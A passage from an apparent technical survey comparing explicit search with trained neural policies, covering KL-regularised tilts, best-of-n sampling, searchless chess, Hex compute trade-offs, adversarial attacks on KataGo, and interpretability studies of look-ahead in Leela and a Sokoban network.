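This penalty puts the prior first and the new policy second, the reverse of the order in the language model objective, so the solution has a different form. As Q falls, a move's probability falls in proportion to 1/(α − Q). This decline is much gentler than an exponential one, so poor moves keep more of their prior probability. Grill and colleagues describe the result as a "smooth version of the arg max". The smoothing fades as the search continues, because λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N.

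The three-move example used to explain AlphaZero's training shows the size of the difference. The moves have priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values of 0.07, 0.11 and 0.60, and λ is about 0.097 after 100 simulations.

| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit counts, with the extra visit | 0.107 | 0.058 | 0.835 |
| Exact solution with the prior first in the KL term | 0.108 | 0.058 | 0.834 |
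| Exponential tilt with the same λ | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.957 |

The match is close partly because the example's values were chosen to fit its visit counts. In a real search the values keep changing, so the target that the counts follow changes too. Grill and colleagues prove that if the target stays fixed, each move's share of the visits is within (K − 1)/(K + N) of its target share, or about 0.02 here. They also show that UCT, an older search rule that doesn't use a prior, approximates a regularised optimum with a different measure of divergence.

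They then replaced the visit counts with the exact solution in a scaled-down version of MuZero. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the modified program did much better than the original with 5 simulations per move, but only marginally better with 50. At 5 simulations, most of the gain came from using the exact solution as the network's training target. The game has up to 18 actions, so five visits can't cover them all, and a promising action found late in the search gets only one or two. The exact solution takes that action's new value into account immediately. In this experiment, a smoother target taken from the same kind of search was easier to learn from.

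### Best-of-n sampling and the tilt

Best-of-n sampling is about the simplest search one can run with a language model. It draws n answers from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the base model is right with probability p, best-of-n is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For the same reward, the exponential tilt multiplies the odds of being right by exp(1/β). On a problem where p = 0.10, best-of-16 succeeds with probability 0.815. This raises the odds from 1 to 9 to about 4.4 to 1, a factor of 39.6. A tilt with β = 1/ln 39.6 ≈ 0.272 gives the same increase.

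If best-of-n breaks ties at random, both methods preserve the relative probabilities among the right answers and among the wrong ones. Once their success rates agree, they therefore have the same output distribution. For this problem, one attempt by a network that reached the tilted optimum would have the same output distribution as the search has with sixteen attempts.

But the match doesn't carry over to other problems.

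| Base success rate | Best-of-16 | Tilt with β = 0.272 | β that would match best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | any |
| 0.01 | 0.149 | 0.286 | 0.351 |
| 0.10 | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.272 |
| 0.50 | over 0.999 | 0.975 | 0.090 |

Best-of-16 multiplies the odds of success by little more than 16 on a hard problem and by thousands on an easy one. The tilt multiplies them by 39.6 on every problem, so a policy trained with one β can't reproduce best-of-16 across problems with different success rates. At its optimum, the policy does better than best-of-16 on the hard problems and worse on the easy ones, although training may never reach that optimum where right answers are rare.

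Dymetman also points out that the choice of β depends on the base model's accuracy. Getting 90% of answers right requires a β of about 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. If it is already right 90% of the time, the best policy is the base model itself.

Matrenok and colleagues study what happens when the objective itself counts several attempts. They replace the average reward with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and keep the KL penalty. The optimum is again an exponential tilt, but each problem now has its own effective β:

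β_eff = β / ( k · (1 − p*)ᵏ⁻¹ )

Here p* is the trained policy's success rate on the problem. When a policy is trained to succeed within k attempts, the effective β is larger on easy problems, so training changes the policy less where it already succeeds. Solving the equations for k = 16 and β = 0.272 gives a success rate of about 0.18 on the problem that started at 0.01 and about 0.24 on the one that started at 0.10. Training a policy to imitate the output of best-of-16 has the opposite bias, since the matching β in the table falls as problems get easier.

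### Rewards with more than two values

When answers can have many different scores, best-of-n and the tilt usually differ even on a single problem. For an example where they coincide, suppose the base model draws a number y uniformly between 0 and 1, and higher numbers are better. The largest of n draws has the density n · yⁿ⁻¹, and a tilt gives the same density if the reward grows with the logarithm of y at the right rate. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that when no two answers have the same reward, the methods coincide exactly only if the rewards are distributed in this way. The theorem doesn't cover right-or-wrong rewards because they produce ties.

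For some other rewards, *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that the two methods become approximately equivalent for long answers whose tokens are independent. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend this to tokens that depend on a limited stretch of the preceding text. The theorem requires a reward that is summed along the answer, which excludes a single check at the end. It also requires n to grow exponentially with length. If the policy may diverge by 0.1 per token, an answer of 100 tokens requires e¹⁰, or about 22,000, samples. The difference per token goes to zero, but the difference over a whole answer may remain.

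The gap can still be small in practice. In the 2024 paper's numerical tests on random distributions, the KL divergence between the two methods stayed below 0.01 with more than 1,000 possible outputs, and below 0.5 even with fewer than ten. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) replaced best-of-n with tilting in an experiment with learned reward models and found that the true reward grew with the amount of comparison data at the same rate as under best-of-n.

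According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), plain best-of-n with a fixed n isn't generally a reliable approximation of the tilt. The paper's soft version draws n answers and picks one at random, with weights proportional to exp(r/β). Its divergence from the tilt shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

### Averages in place of maxima

The second kind of smoothing concerns the objective. If a program always returns its top-ranked answer, a small change to its parameters usually leaves both the ranking and the reward unchanged. Occasionally the change swaps the top two answers and the reward jumps. Neither case gives a gradient to follow. If the program instead samples its answer from a policy π with parameters φ, the average reward changes smoothly with φ, even when each answer is either right or wrong.

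Suppose a policy has a single parameter φ and answers correctly with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−φ), earning a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Its average reward is p, and the slope with respect to φ is p(1 − p). Methods such as REINFORCE can work because this average has a gradient even though the reward for each answer is either 0 or 1.

This replacement doesn't change the optimum. The average reward can't exceed the maximum, and it equals the maximum when all the probability is on the best answers. The highest average reward over all possible policies is therefore the reward that a complete search would find. But gradient ascent on a network's parameters can stop at a worse policy, and the network may not be able to represent the best one.

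The objective does not keep the policy random either. Korbak and colleagues point out that without a KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, which they call distribution collapse. Dymetman notes that with right-or-wrong rewards, the objective has the same value for every policy that is always right. A model that writes the same correct proof every time scores 1, and so does a model that varies among a hundred correct proofs. So a smooth objective explains how training finds a good policy, but the finished policy may not be smooth at all.

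### Rare correct answers

Smoothing the objective doesn't help much where correct answers are rare. In the one-parameter example, the slope is 0.09 when p = 0.10, about 0.01 when p = 0.01 and about 0.000001 when p is one in a million. If a program estimates the slope from batches of 16 samples, only about one batch in 62,500 would contain a correct answer in the last case. The other batches would give no indication of which way to move the parameter.

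The KL penalty also limits how much an answer's probability can rise. A bound in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) implies that, for rewards between 0 and 1, a tilt can't multiply any answer's probability by more than exp(1/β). With β = 0.272 the limit is 39.6, so a one-in-a-million answer rises to at most about 40 in a million. A smaller β allows a larger increase, but the policy has to move further from the base model to achieve it. If the base model is right with probability p, Dymetman's formula implies that a policy that is always right has a KL divergence from it of at least −ln p, which is 2.3 for p = 0.10, 4.6 for p = 0.01 and 13.8 for one in a million.

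If the base rate is exactly zero, neither best-of-n nor the tilt can help, because both only reweight answers that the base model already gives. A standard language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so in practice a zero rate means that correct answers are too rare to find in a feasible number of samples.

A tree search can sometimes do better than best-of-n sampling because it doesn't have to find a whole solution by luck. In AlphaZero, the exploration bonus and the value estimates can together uncover a good move that has a low prior, without searching to the end of the game. Best-of-n can't do this because it scores only finished answers. So what a policy loses by smoothing also depends on the kind of search we compare it with.

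### One network for many states

So far each problem has had its own probabilities, as if training could adjust one problem without affecting the rest. But a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them, so states it represents similarly tend to get similar answers, even when the correct answers differ.

The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi starts by moving the smallest disk to peg C when there are nine disks and to peg B when there are ten. The two starting positions look almost the same, and a network that doesn't detect whether the number of disks is odd or even can't determine which move is right. If it learns by imitating a search and is trained on both positions equally often, its best fit is to give each move a probability of one half. If it learns from reward alone and 60% of its puzzles have nine disks, its best policy is to always move to C and get every ten-disk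 puzzle wrong. A search avoids this problem because it works from the exact position it is given.

Dymetman built a tiny language model with this defect. It generates three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and an answer is right if the last token equals the first. But the trained policy conditions only on the middle token when it chooses the last one. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are right, and the base model produces one of them about 35% of the time.

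As β fell, the policy's success rate rose almost to 1 because the policy shifted to the three correct sequences that repeat a single token, not because it learned to match the first token. Copying the previous token is enough to produce these sequences. At β = 0.2 the policy put 97% of its probability on the three together, and at β = 0.1 it produced just one of them 97% of the time. It rarely produced the other six correct sequences, which make up about half of the base model's correct answers. A policy that affects which states it reaches can therefore deal with confusing states by avoiding them.

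The collapse came from the path that training took as well as from the shared parameters. Dymetman also trained a policy that could see both earlier tokens, and so could represent the full range of right answers, but it still collapsed under gradient ascent when β was small.

Treating similar states alike also has advantages. It gives the network an answer for positions that no search has examined, and it can average out errors in individual searches. This averaging may be part of why the Hex network came to win slightly more than half its games against the plain tree search it had first learned from. How much is lost depends on the task. In *Control as Hybrid Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020), a policy proposed a plan for moving a point through a small hole in a wall, and a planner refined it. The policy's proposals had little influence on the final plan early in training,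 but by the end the planner's refinement made almost no difference.

For this kind of smoothing, "smoothed search" is only an analogy. The tilt has an explicit formula, whose parameter β sets how far the policy is from a maximum. No comparable formula gives a network's answer in one state as a known average of the search results in nearby states. Which states count as nearby depends on the network's architecture, its training data and how far training has gone. The amortisation gap, the amount by which the network's answer falls short of what a fresh optimisation would find, therefore has to be measured for each network and task.

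## How much search a trained network can replace

Measuring an amortisation gap requires a new optimisation for each case, which takes fairly little computation in robot control. In most chess and Go positions nobody knows the best move, so researchers instead compare how well a program plays with and without its search.

### The amortisation gap in continuous control

Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, measured the gap on simulated robots that learn to hop, walk and run. Their policy network takes a state s and returns the mean and spread of a normal distribution over motor commands. For each state, training tries to maximise

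J(π; s) = E[ Q(s, a) ] − α · KL(π ‖ p)

where a is drawn from π. This is the KL-regularised objective again, with a learned value function Q as the reward and α as the price of divergence. The reference policy p is uniform here, so the penalty only discourages the policy from settling on a single action. If π_φ is the distribution that the network returns and π̂ is the best normal distribution for that state, the amortisation gap is

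gap(s) = J(π̂; s) − J(π_φ; s)

which is never negative.

Marino and colleagues estimated the gap in 100 states that the policy had visited. In each state, they started from the network's output and adjusted the mean and spread directly with 100 steps of gradient ascent on J, leaving the network's parameters unchanged. The resulting rise in J, which is the estimated gap, was small compared with J itself. Adding 50 such steps before every action of a trained policy did not noticeably improve the robots' performance.

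The gap mattered more during training. A policy collects its own data, and if its answers are slightly off, it seldom tries the actions with the highest estimated values. Marino and colleagues therefore built a policy network that receives the gradient of J and revises its answer five times before acting. It matched or beat the ordinary one-pass network on every task. Part of the advantage came from reaching different good actions on different runs, since a one-pass network with a more flexible distribution caught up on two of the three tasks where they tried it.

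The revising network could also switch to a new value function without retraining, because the gradient it receives depends on the function in use. A one-pass network would keep giving its old answers until it was retrained.

These small gaps don't show that a network can replace a tree search. Both answers rely on the same learned value function, Q, and further optimisation can exploit its errors. Giving the revising network five extra revisions at test time reduced the estimated gap, but the robots did slightly worse on two tasks. The fresh optimisation also searches only for a next action with a higher Q value, without simulating what happens afterwards. A tree search uses that simulation to detect wrong value estimates.

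### Board games with and without search

Removing the search from a chess program costs far more. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with the same basic design. Each played in three versions, with these Elo ratings:

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | 400 simulations per move |
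|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

AlphaZero's policy network alone is 693 Elo points weaker than the full program, which means an expected score of about 2% against it. For Leela the difference is 566 points, or an expected score of about 4%. Searching with 400 simulations per move added 693 points to AlphaZero even though its network had already learned from 44 million games of self-play with search.

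The value networks do better than the policy networks, but to choose a move with a value network, a program has to evaluate the position after each legal move, which is already a search one move deep. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) reports that even this one-move search chooses better moves than a pure policy network.

Additional search helps less as the search grows. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a rating of 1,658 for a network's policy alone and 3,251 for the same network with 100,000 searches per move. The rating rose by an average of about 320 points for each tenfold increase in searches, but the last tenfold increase added only 137. A much smaller network, distilled from the large one, reached 2,873 with 100,000 searches, so deep search did not make up for what the smaller network had lost.

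In Go, a network without search is already strong by human standards. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that KataGo's best network at the time, playing without search, was about as strong as a top-100 European player. For a later KataGo network, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 simulations per move.

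### Chess without a search tree

Ruoss and colleagues also tried to fit as much search as possible into one network. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine of the time, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations from about 530 million positions, equivalent to about 24 years of continuous computation. They then trained a 16-layer transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimated chance of winning after each move. To play, the program predicts this chance for every legal move and chooses the move with the highest prediction.

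The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, about as many as AlphaZero with 400 simulations (95.6%). Memorisation can't explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

But the network was still weaker than Stockfish. Its tournament rating was 2,299, against 2,711 for the version of Stockfish that had labelled its training data, so it would score only about 9% against that version. Larger networks played better, but the gains shrank. A network with 9 million parameters was rated 2,025, one with 136 million was rated 2,259, and doubling that size added another 40 points. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether further scaling would close the gap.

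Against bots on Lichess the rating was also 2,299, almost 600 points below the rating against humans. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons: humans resign lost games while bots play on; the two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable; and the network makes occasional tactical mistakes that bots may punish more. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) uses the same two figures to argue that ratings for searchless chess depend on the pool of opponents. For the same reason, neither figure can be compared with the rating of 3,652 that *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives for Stockfish, which comes from a list that ranks computer programs.

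Some of the network's failures come from choosing each move in isolation. Its input is the current position without the history of the game, so it can't detect that a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. When it is winning easily, it predicts a nearly 100% chance of winning for many moves, and it may switch between plans without ever finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues fixed the second problem by letting Stockfish choose the move whenever the top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish agreed. The program therefore used a little search, but only in positions it was already winning.

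It is also debatable whether the program is searchless in the rest of the game, since scoring every legal move is a one-move search. A network that outputs a move in a single pass is a stricter test. With 9 million parameters, such a network solved 65.7% of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for one that scored every move. Most of this difference seems to come from the training data, since scoring every move gives about thirty times as many examples.

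Later networks play well in a single pass. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a 15-layer Leela network that won all five of its games against a human rated above 2,100. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a Leela network that found the only move to save a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break. Fortresses are hard for tree search because nothing decisive happens however far ahead it looks. Playing strength alone doesn't show whether such networks look ahead internally.

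*Chessformer* (2026) compresses Leela into a 191-million-parameter network that plays without search, then puts that network back into the full engine. Versions of Leela with this kind of network have won several elite computer tournaments in which Stockfish also played. In competitive chess, then, developers have used better networks to strengthen search rather than replace it.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* also argues that training a network to imitate a search is a poor fit for playing without one. AlphaZero's training target shows why. A network that guides a search can safely give a dubious move some probability because the search will check it, but a network that plays alone has no such check and most needs to get the top move right.

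### Trading training for search in Hex

These comparisons show what a given network loses without its search, but not how much extra training would make up for the loss. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured that amount for Hex, where an existing program plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9 and so provides a fixed standard.

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using 64-node search trees. On the 9×9 board, he then tested saved versions of the networks with trees of 1 to 512 nodes, where a one-node tree is the network alone. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalyses his data, points out that the search used in training never changed, so differences between tree sizes are due entirely to search at test time.

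For the same playing strength, each tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a fifteenfold amount of test-time compute. If T is the training compute and t is the test-time compute, this means that along a line of equal strength

T · t^0.85 ≈ constant

where 0.85 is log 10 / log 15. To divide test-time compute by 64, one needs about 34 times as much training. The trade continues until the tree has shrunk to one node and there is no search left to remove.

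Whether it is worth training longer to reduce search depends on how much the program will play. Suppose training takes T units of compute and all later play takes S. Ten times the training changes the total from T + S to 10T + S/15, which is less once S is more than about 9.6 times T. Longer training therefore makes sense for a program that will play millions of games, but not for one that will play only a few and can rely on search.

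Jones had expected that improving play would take much less compute at test time than in training, and was surprised that one could be traded for the other at such similar rates. His explanation is that a search has to deal with only one position, while training has to prepare for every position that might come up.

The amount of search that a given amount of training compute can replace probably differs between games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that playing strength rose considerably more slowly with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago than in Jones's Hex data. The training compute needed also rises steeply with the size of the problem. In Hex, perfect play took seven times as much for each step up in board size, so a board three sizes larger would need about 343 times as much if the trend continued.

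### What a network of fixed depth can't do

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang calls it mysterious that a ten-layer network can amortise such a deep search of the game tree. Part of the answer must be that the network doesn't have to repeat the search step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, knowing whether the number of disks is odd or even is enough to choose the first move. If good positions have features that a network can recognise, the network can skip most of the search's calculation.

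Some problems have no known shortcut of this kind. In one example, each of n numbered boxes contains a slip with the number of another box. The task is to find which box you reach if you start at box 1 and move n times, each time to the box named on the current box's slip.

A transformer reads all the slips in parallel, but its layers work one after another. If each layer follows one slip, a network with L layers can take L steps. A faster method doubles the number of steps with each layer. For every box, the first layer follows the slip to another box, looks up the slip there, and records where two steps lead. The second layer uses those records to find where four steps lead, and so on, so ten layers are enough for 1,024 steps. But the number of layers still has to grow as log₂ n, so with this method any fixed network fails once the chain is long enough.

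Probably no method lets a transformer with a fixed number of layers follow arbitrarily long chains of pointers in one pass, though nobody has proved this. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from earlier results showing that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve. Following pointers is as hard as any problem in L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a very small working memory. Most theorists believe that some problems in L lie outside TC⁰. If they are right, following arbitrarily long chains also lies outside TC⁰, and no transformer that answers immediately can do it.

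Writing down intermediate steps removes the obstacle. The model writes the number of the box it has reached, reads it back, looks up one slip and writes the next number. Each step needs only a fixed number of layers, and n steps solve the problem. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), the network's depth limits how many serial computations it can perform, and T intermediate steps raise that limit to T.

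How much this helps depends on how the number of steps the model may write grows with the length of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a logarithmic number adds little, because the model stays within L. A linear number is enough to recognise every regular language, which covers tasks such as tracking five cups through a long series of shuffles. With a polynomial number, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites this last result as the start of this line of work.

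These theorems concern what some setting of the weights could compute, and training may not find that setting. They also apply to families of problems that grow without limit. Ordinary chess always has 64 squares, so the theorems don't rule out a network that plays it perfectly. In the chess experiments, depth did not seem to be the main constraint at the size tested. Ruoss and colleagues compared networks with the same number of parameters but different depths. Those with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5% of the puzzles, while those with 2 or 4 layers did much worse.

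### Unfamiliar positions in Go

Ratings measure average play, mostly in positions similar to those from training. Wang and colleagues looked for positions where KataGo fails. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo and let it query KataGo's network to predict the replies. Training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. Human amateurs can beat the adversary, but it won all 1,000 of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search.

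The adversary lures KataGo into building a loop of connected stones, then captures all of them. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and that estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

Search made the attack less effective but did not stop it. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than the best humans. When KataGo used ten million simulations, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. This is probably because the search scores positions with the same value network that misjudges the loop, so it can correct the error only in lines that reach the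 capture.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such loops. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a retrained network that used just 32 simulations. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of its games against a retrained network that used 4,096.

Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternately trained attackers and defenders for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, in case the local processing was what made the loops hard to see. They managed to train a successful attacker against every defence. How far extra search helped varied a great deal:

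| Attack | Win rate with less search | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack on undefended KataGo | 97.3% at 4,096 simulations | 72% at 10 million |
| Retrained attack on a 2023 KataGo network | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| New attack on the nine-round defender | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |

In the last case, search repaired the weakness almost completely. But another attacker, the last one from the nine rounds, won 42% of its games against the same defender at 65,536 simulations. With the same amount of search, other attackers beat KataGo's May 2024 network in 56% of games and the vision transformer in 78%. So a search large enough to stop one attack may not stop the next.

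Since the vision transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause. A program that only plays copies of itself gains little by building or attacking these loops, so its search rarely examines such positions during training and gives the network few correct evaluations to learn from.

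## Whether trained networks search internally

A network that picks good chess moves in a single pass may be recognising patterns, or it may have learned to look ahead within its layers. To find out which, researchers have examined the internals of networks that play without a planner, mainly Leela's chess network and a smaller one that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

### What internal search would look like

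If a network plans, researchers should be able to read its future moves from its activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer. Changing those activations should change what the network does, and more computation should improve its answers. Researchers should also be able to give the planning process a new goal and get a plan for that goal.

This last property is called retargetability. In the forum essay *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, johnswentworth (2022) defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it or scores well on it. For example, a program looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle solves smaller problems, such as getting to Sacramento, and uses a heuristic such as straight-line distance to decide which to work on. Since each smaller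 problem is also a route-finding problem, the program can call itself with a new start and goal, but only if it is retargetable. johnswentworth complains that people instead picture search as producing whole plans and throwing out the bad ones.

The definition specifies a system's inputs and outputs but not how it gets from one to the other. Oliver Sourbut objects in a comment that it seems to include the standard formula for fitting a line to data, which gives the best answer to many different problems without comparing alternatives. So retargetability alone doesn't show that a system searches in the usual sense.

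The essay builds on a 2019 argument by Hubinger and colleagues about why training might produce a search procedure that nobody asked for. They coined the term mesa-optimiser for a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. They argue that training favours compact policies, and that a policy for many different problems can be more compact if it stores one method for finding answers instead of all the answers. Ivan Vendrov replies in the comments that ordinary training favours small weights, which need not mean a short description. He also expects the benefit of reusing one procedure on many smaller problems to appear only in recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly. Leela's transformer passes through its layers once, so on his view it is less likely than a recurrent network to search.

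### Look-ahead in Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, without its tree search. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it computes about a particular square. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solves and a weaker Leela network doesn't. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the checkmate is the third move.

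Their main method was activation patching. For each puzzle they made a slightly altered position, for example by adding or removing a piece, and chose alterations that affected the strong network's output much more than the weak network's. They then ran the strong network on the original position but replaced its activations on one square, at one layer, with those from the altered position. At layer 10, doing this on the square where the third move lands lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

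In later layers the first move's square matters most, so information seems to travel from h4 to g6 in the example. Jenner and colleagues traced part of this to one attention head, a component that carries information between squares. They cut a single link in that head, from the third move's square to the first move's. This link is one of about 1.5 million attention values, yet cutting it lowered the log-odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 links together had much less effect.

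Other heads follow the legal moves of knights, bishops or rooks. In puzzles with longer solutions, Jenner and colleagues stopped these heads from carrying information about what the moved piece could do after the third move. This lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to predict where the third move would land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

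This is good evidence that the network uses information about a later move. But Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play and did not test whether the network compares it with others. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for such comparisons in 609 puzzles with alternative lines. Disrupting the squares that mattered to one line often led the network to choose the other, as one would expect if it had considered both.

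Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although the probe's accuracy for the seventh was low and that move seems to be near the limit. The mechanism varies with the kind of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. When the first three moves all go to different squares, patching any single head has no strong effect. The squares of the opponent's replies have no significant direct effect, though probes can detect some information about them. This is more puzzling for the search interpretation, because a chess search has to consider replies. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter.

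*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* splits a Leela network's computation into simpler components and follows the ones that affect each candidate move. It reports that the computations for different moves run largely in parallel. In one position White can checkmate immediately with a queen move, which even the shallowest explicit search would find. The network gives that move a probability of only 28.8% and gives a pawn capture 35.8%. The paper traces the error to components that overestimate one of Black's defensive resources.

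### Correct moves that later layers discard

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that errors like this are common. They adapted a technique that shows which move the network would choose if it stopped after a given layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer ranks the correct move first but the final output does not. They repeated the look-ahead experiments on 8,648 such puzzles, and the results resembled those from solved puzzles. A probe could still read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, and cutting the same attention link still lowered the correct move's probability.

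So look-ahead does contribute to the right answer in these puzzles, but later computation overrides that answer. In 63.4% of them, the right move is still ranked first just before the network's last feed-forward step. The solution usually involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaces it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that late layers bias the network towards safe play, so they shifted the activations at layer 13 to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. It also solved about a third of a group of puzzles that no layer had solved, so the shift does more than undo the override.

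The training target doesn't explain these errors. Leela's own tree search puts an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move in these puzzles, so training on these positions would have pushed the network towards that move. The last layer does harm here but improves play overall. In Sandmann and colleagues' tournament, the full network reaches a rating of 2,268, compared with 1,670 when moves are chosen after the second-last layer. A preference for safety is presumably right in most games, and puzzles are selected to be the exceptions.

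In 97.0% of the lost puzzles, the network's value output rates the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose, so a program that compared those two positions would nearly always choose correctly. The policy network produces its move without making that comparison, unlike a search that ends by taking the best option it has found.

### The objection from learned associations

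All these measurements could be accurate even if Leela does not search. A network trained on thousands of knight sacrifices followed by rook checkmates might recognise the whole pattern at once, with h4 as one part of it. A probe would then find the third move, and damaging the activations on h4 would disrupt this recognition and change the output.

The patching experiments do rule out the weaker objection that the future move is readable but the network doesn't use it. They don't show how the network arrived at that move. Choosing puzzles that a weaker network fails helps only a little, because a stronger network may just have learned more patterns. There is a precedent in arithmetic, where Nikankin and colleagues (cited by Sandmann and colleagues) found that networks use a collection of heuristics rather than a general algorithm.

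Some of the evidence is hard to explain with fixed patterns alone, especially the attention heads that follow a piece's legal moves from a square it hasn't yet reached. But Jenner and colleagues admit they have no precise description of how the look-ahead works. A proper answer to the objection would have to show a network applying the rules of the game step by step and dropping a line that fails, even in unfamiliar positions. The Sokoban experiments come much closer to this.

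### A recurrent network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid but can't pull them, so one wrong push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues used model-free reinforcement learning to train a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) to play Sokoban. The best version has three layers, each with a grid of memory cells that matches the board. It runs through all three layers three times before every action, using the same weights each time, and keeps its memory from one action to the next.

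After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of new levels, while an agent with a built-in learned model for simulating the future solved 84%. After 20 million steps, the DRC already solved 80%, while no other method that Guez and colleagues tested solved more than 25%. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that giving the network more time to compute, by showing it the first position ten times before it had to act, raised its solve rate by 4.7%.

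Guez and colleagues argued that the signs of planning are good results on new layouts, quick learning and better play with more thinking time. They avoided defining planning by a network's inner workings, and asked what one should say about a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. But in their own comparison, a large network without recurrence solved 96% of levels, so judging by results has a weakness, since a high score doesn't by itself require a planner that improves its plan over time.

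*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) retrained the DRC and measured the gain from eight extra thinking steps throughout training. The gain appeared within the first 70 million training steps, then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones. A plausible explanation is that the network gradually learned to solve medium levels without the extra time, which would be amortisation within a single network.

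Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for planning inside the network. To count as a planner, it had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Each probe had 160 parameters and received the activations for only one square, so it could hardly have worked out a route by itself. Probes trained on the network's activations did far better than probes trained on the raw board.

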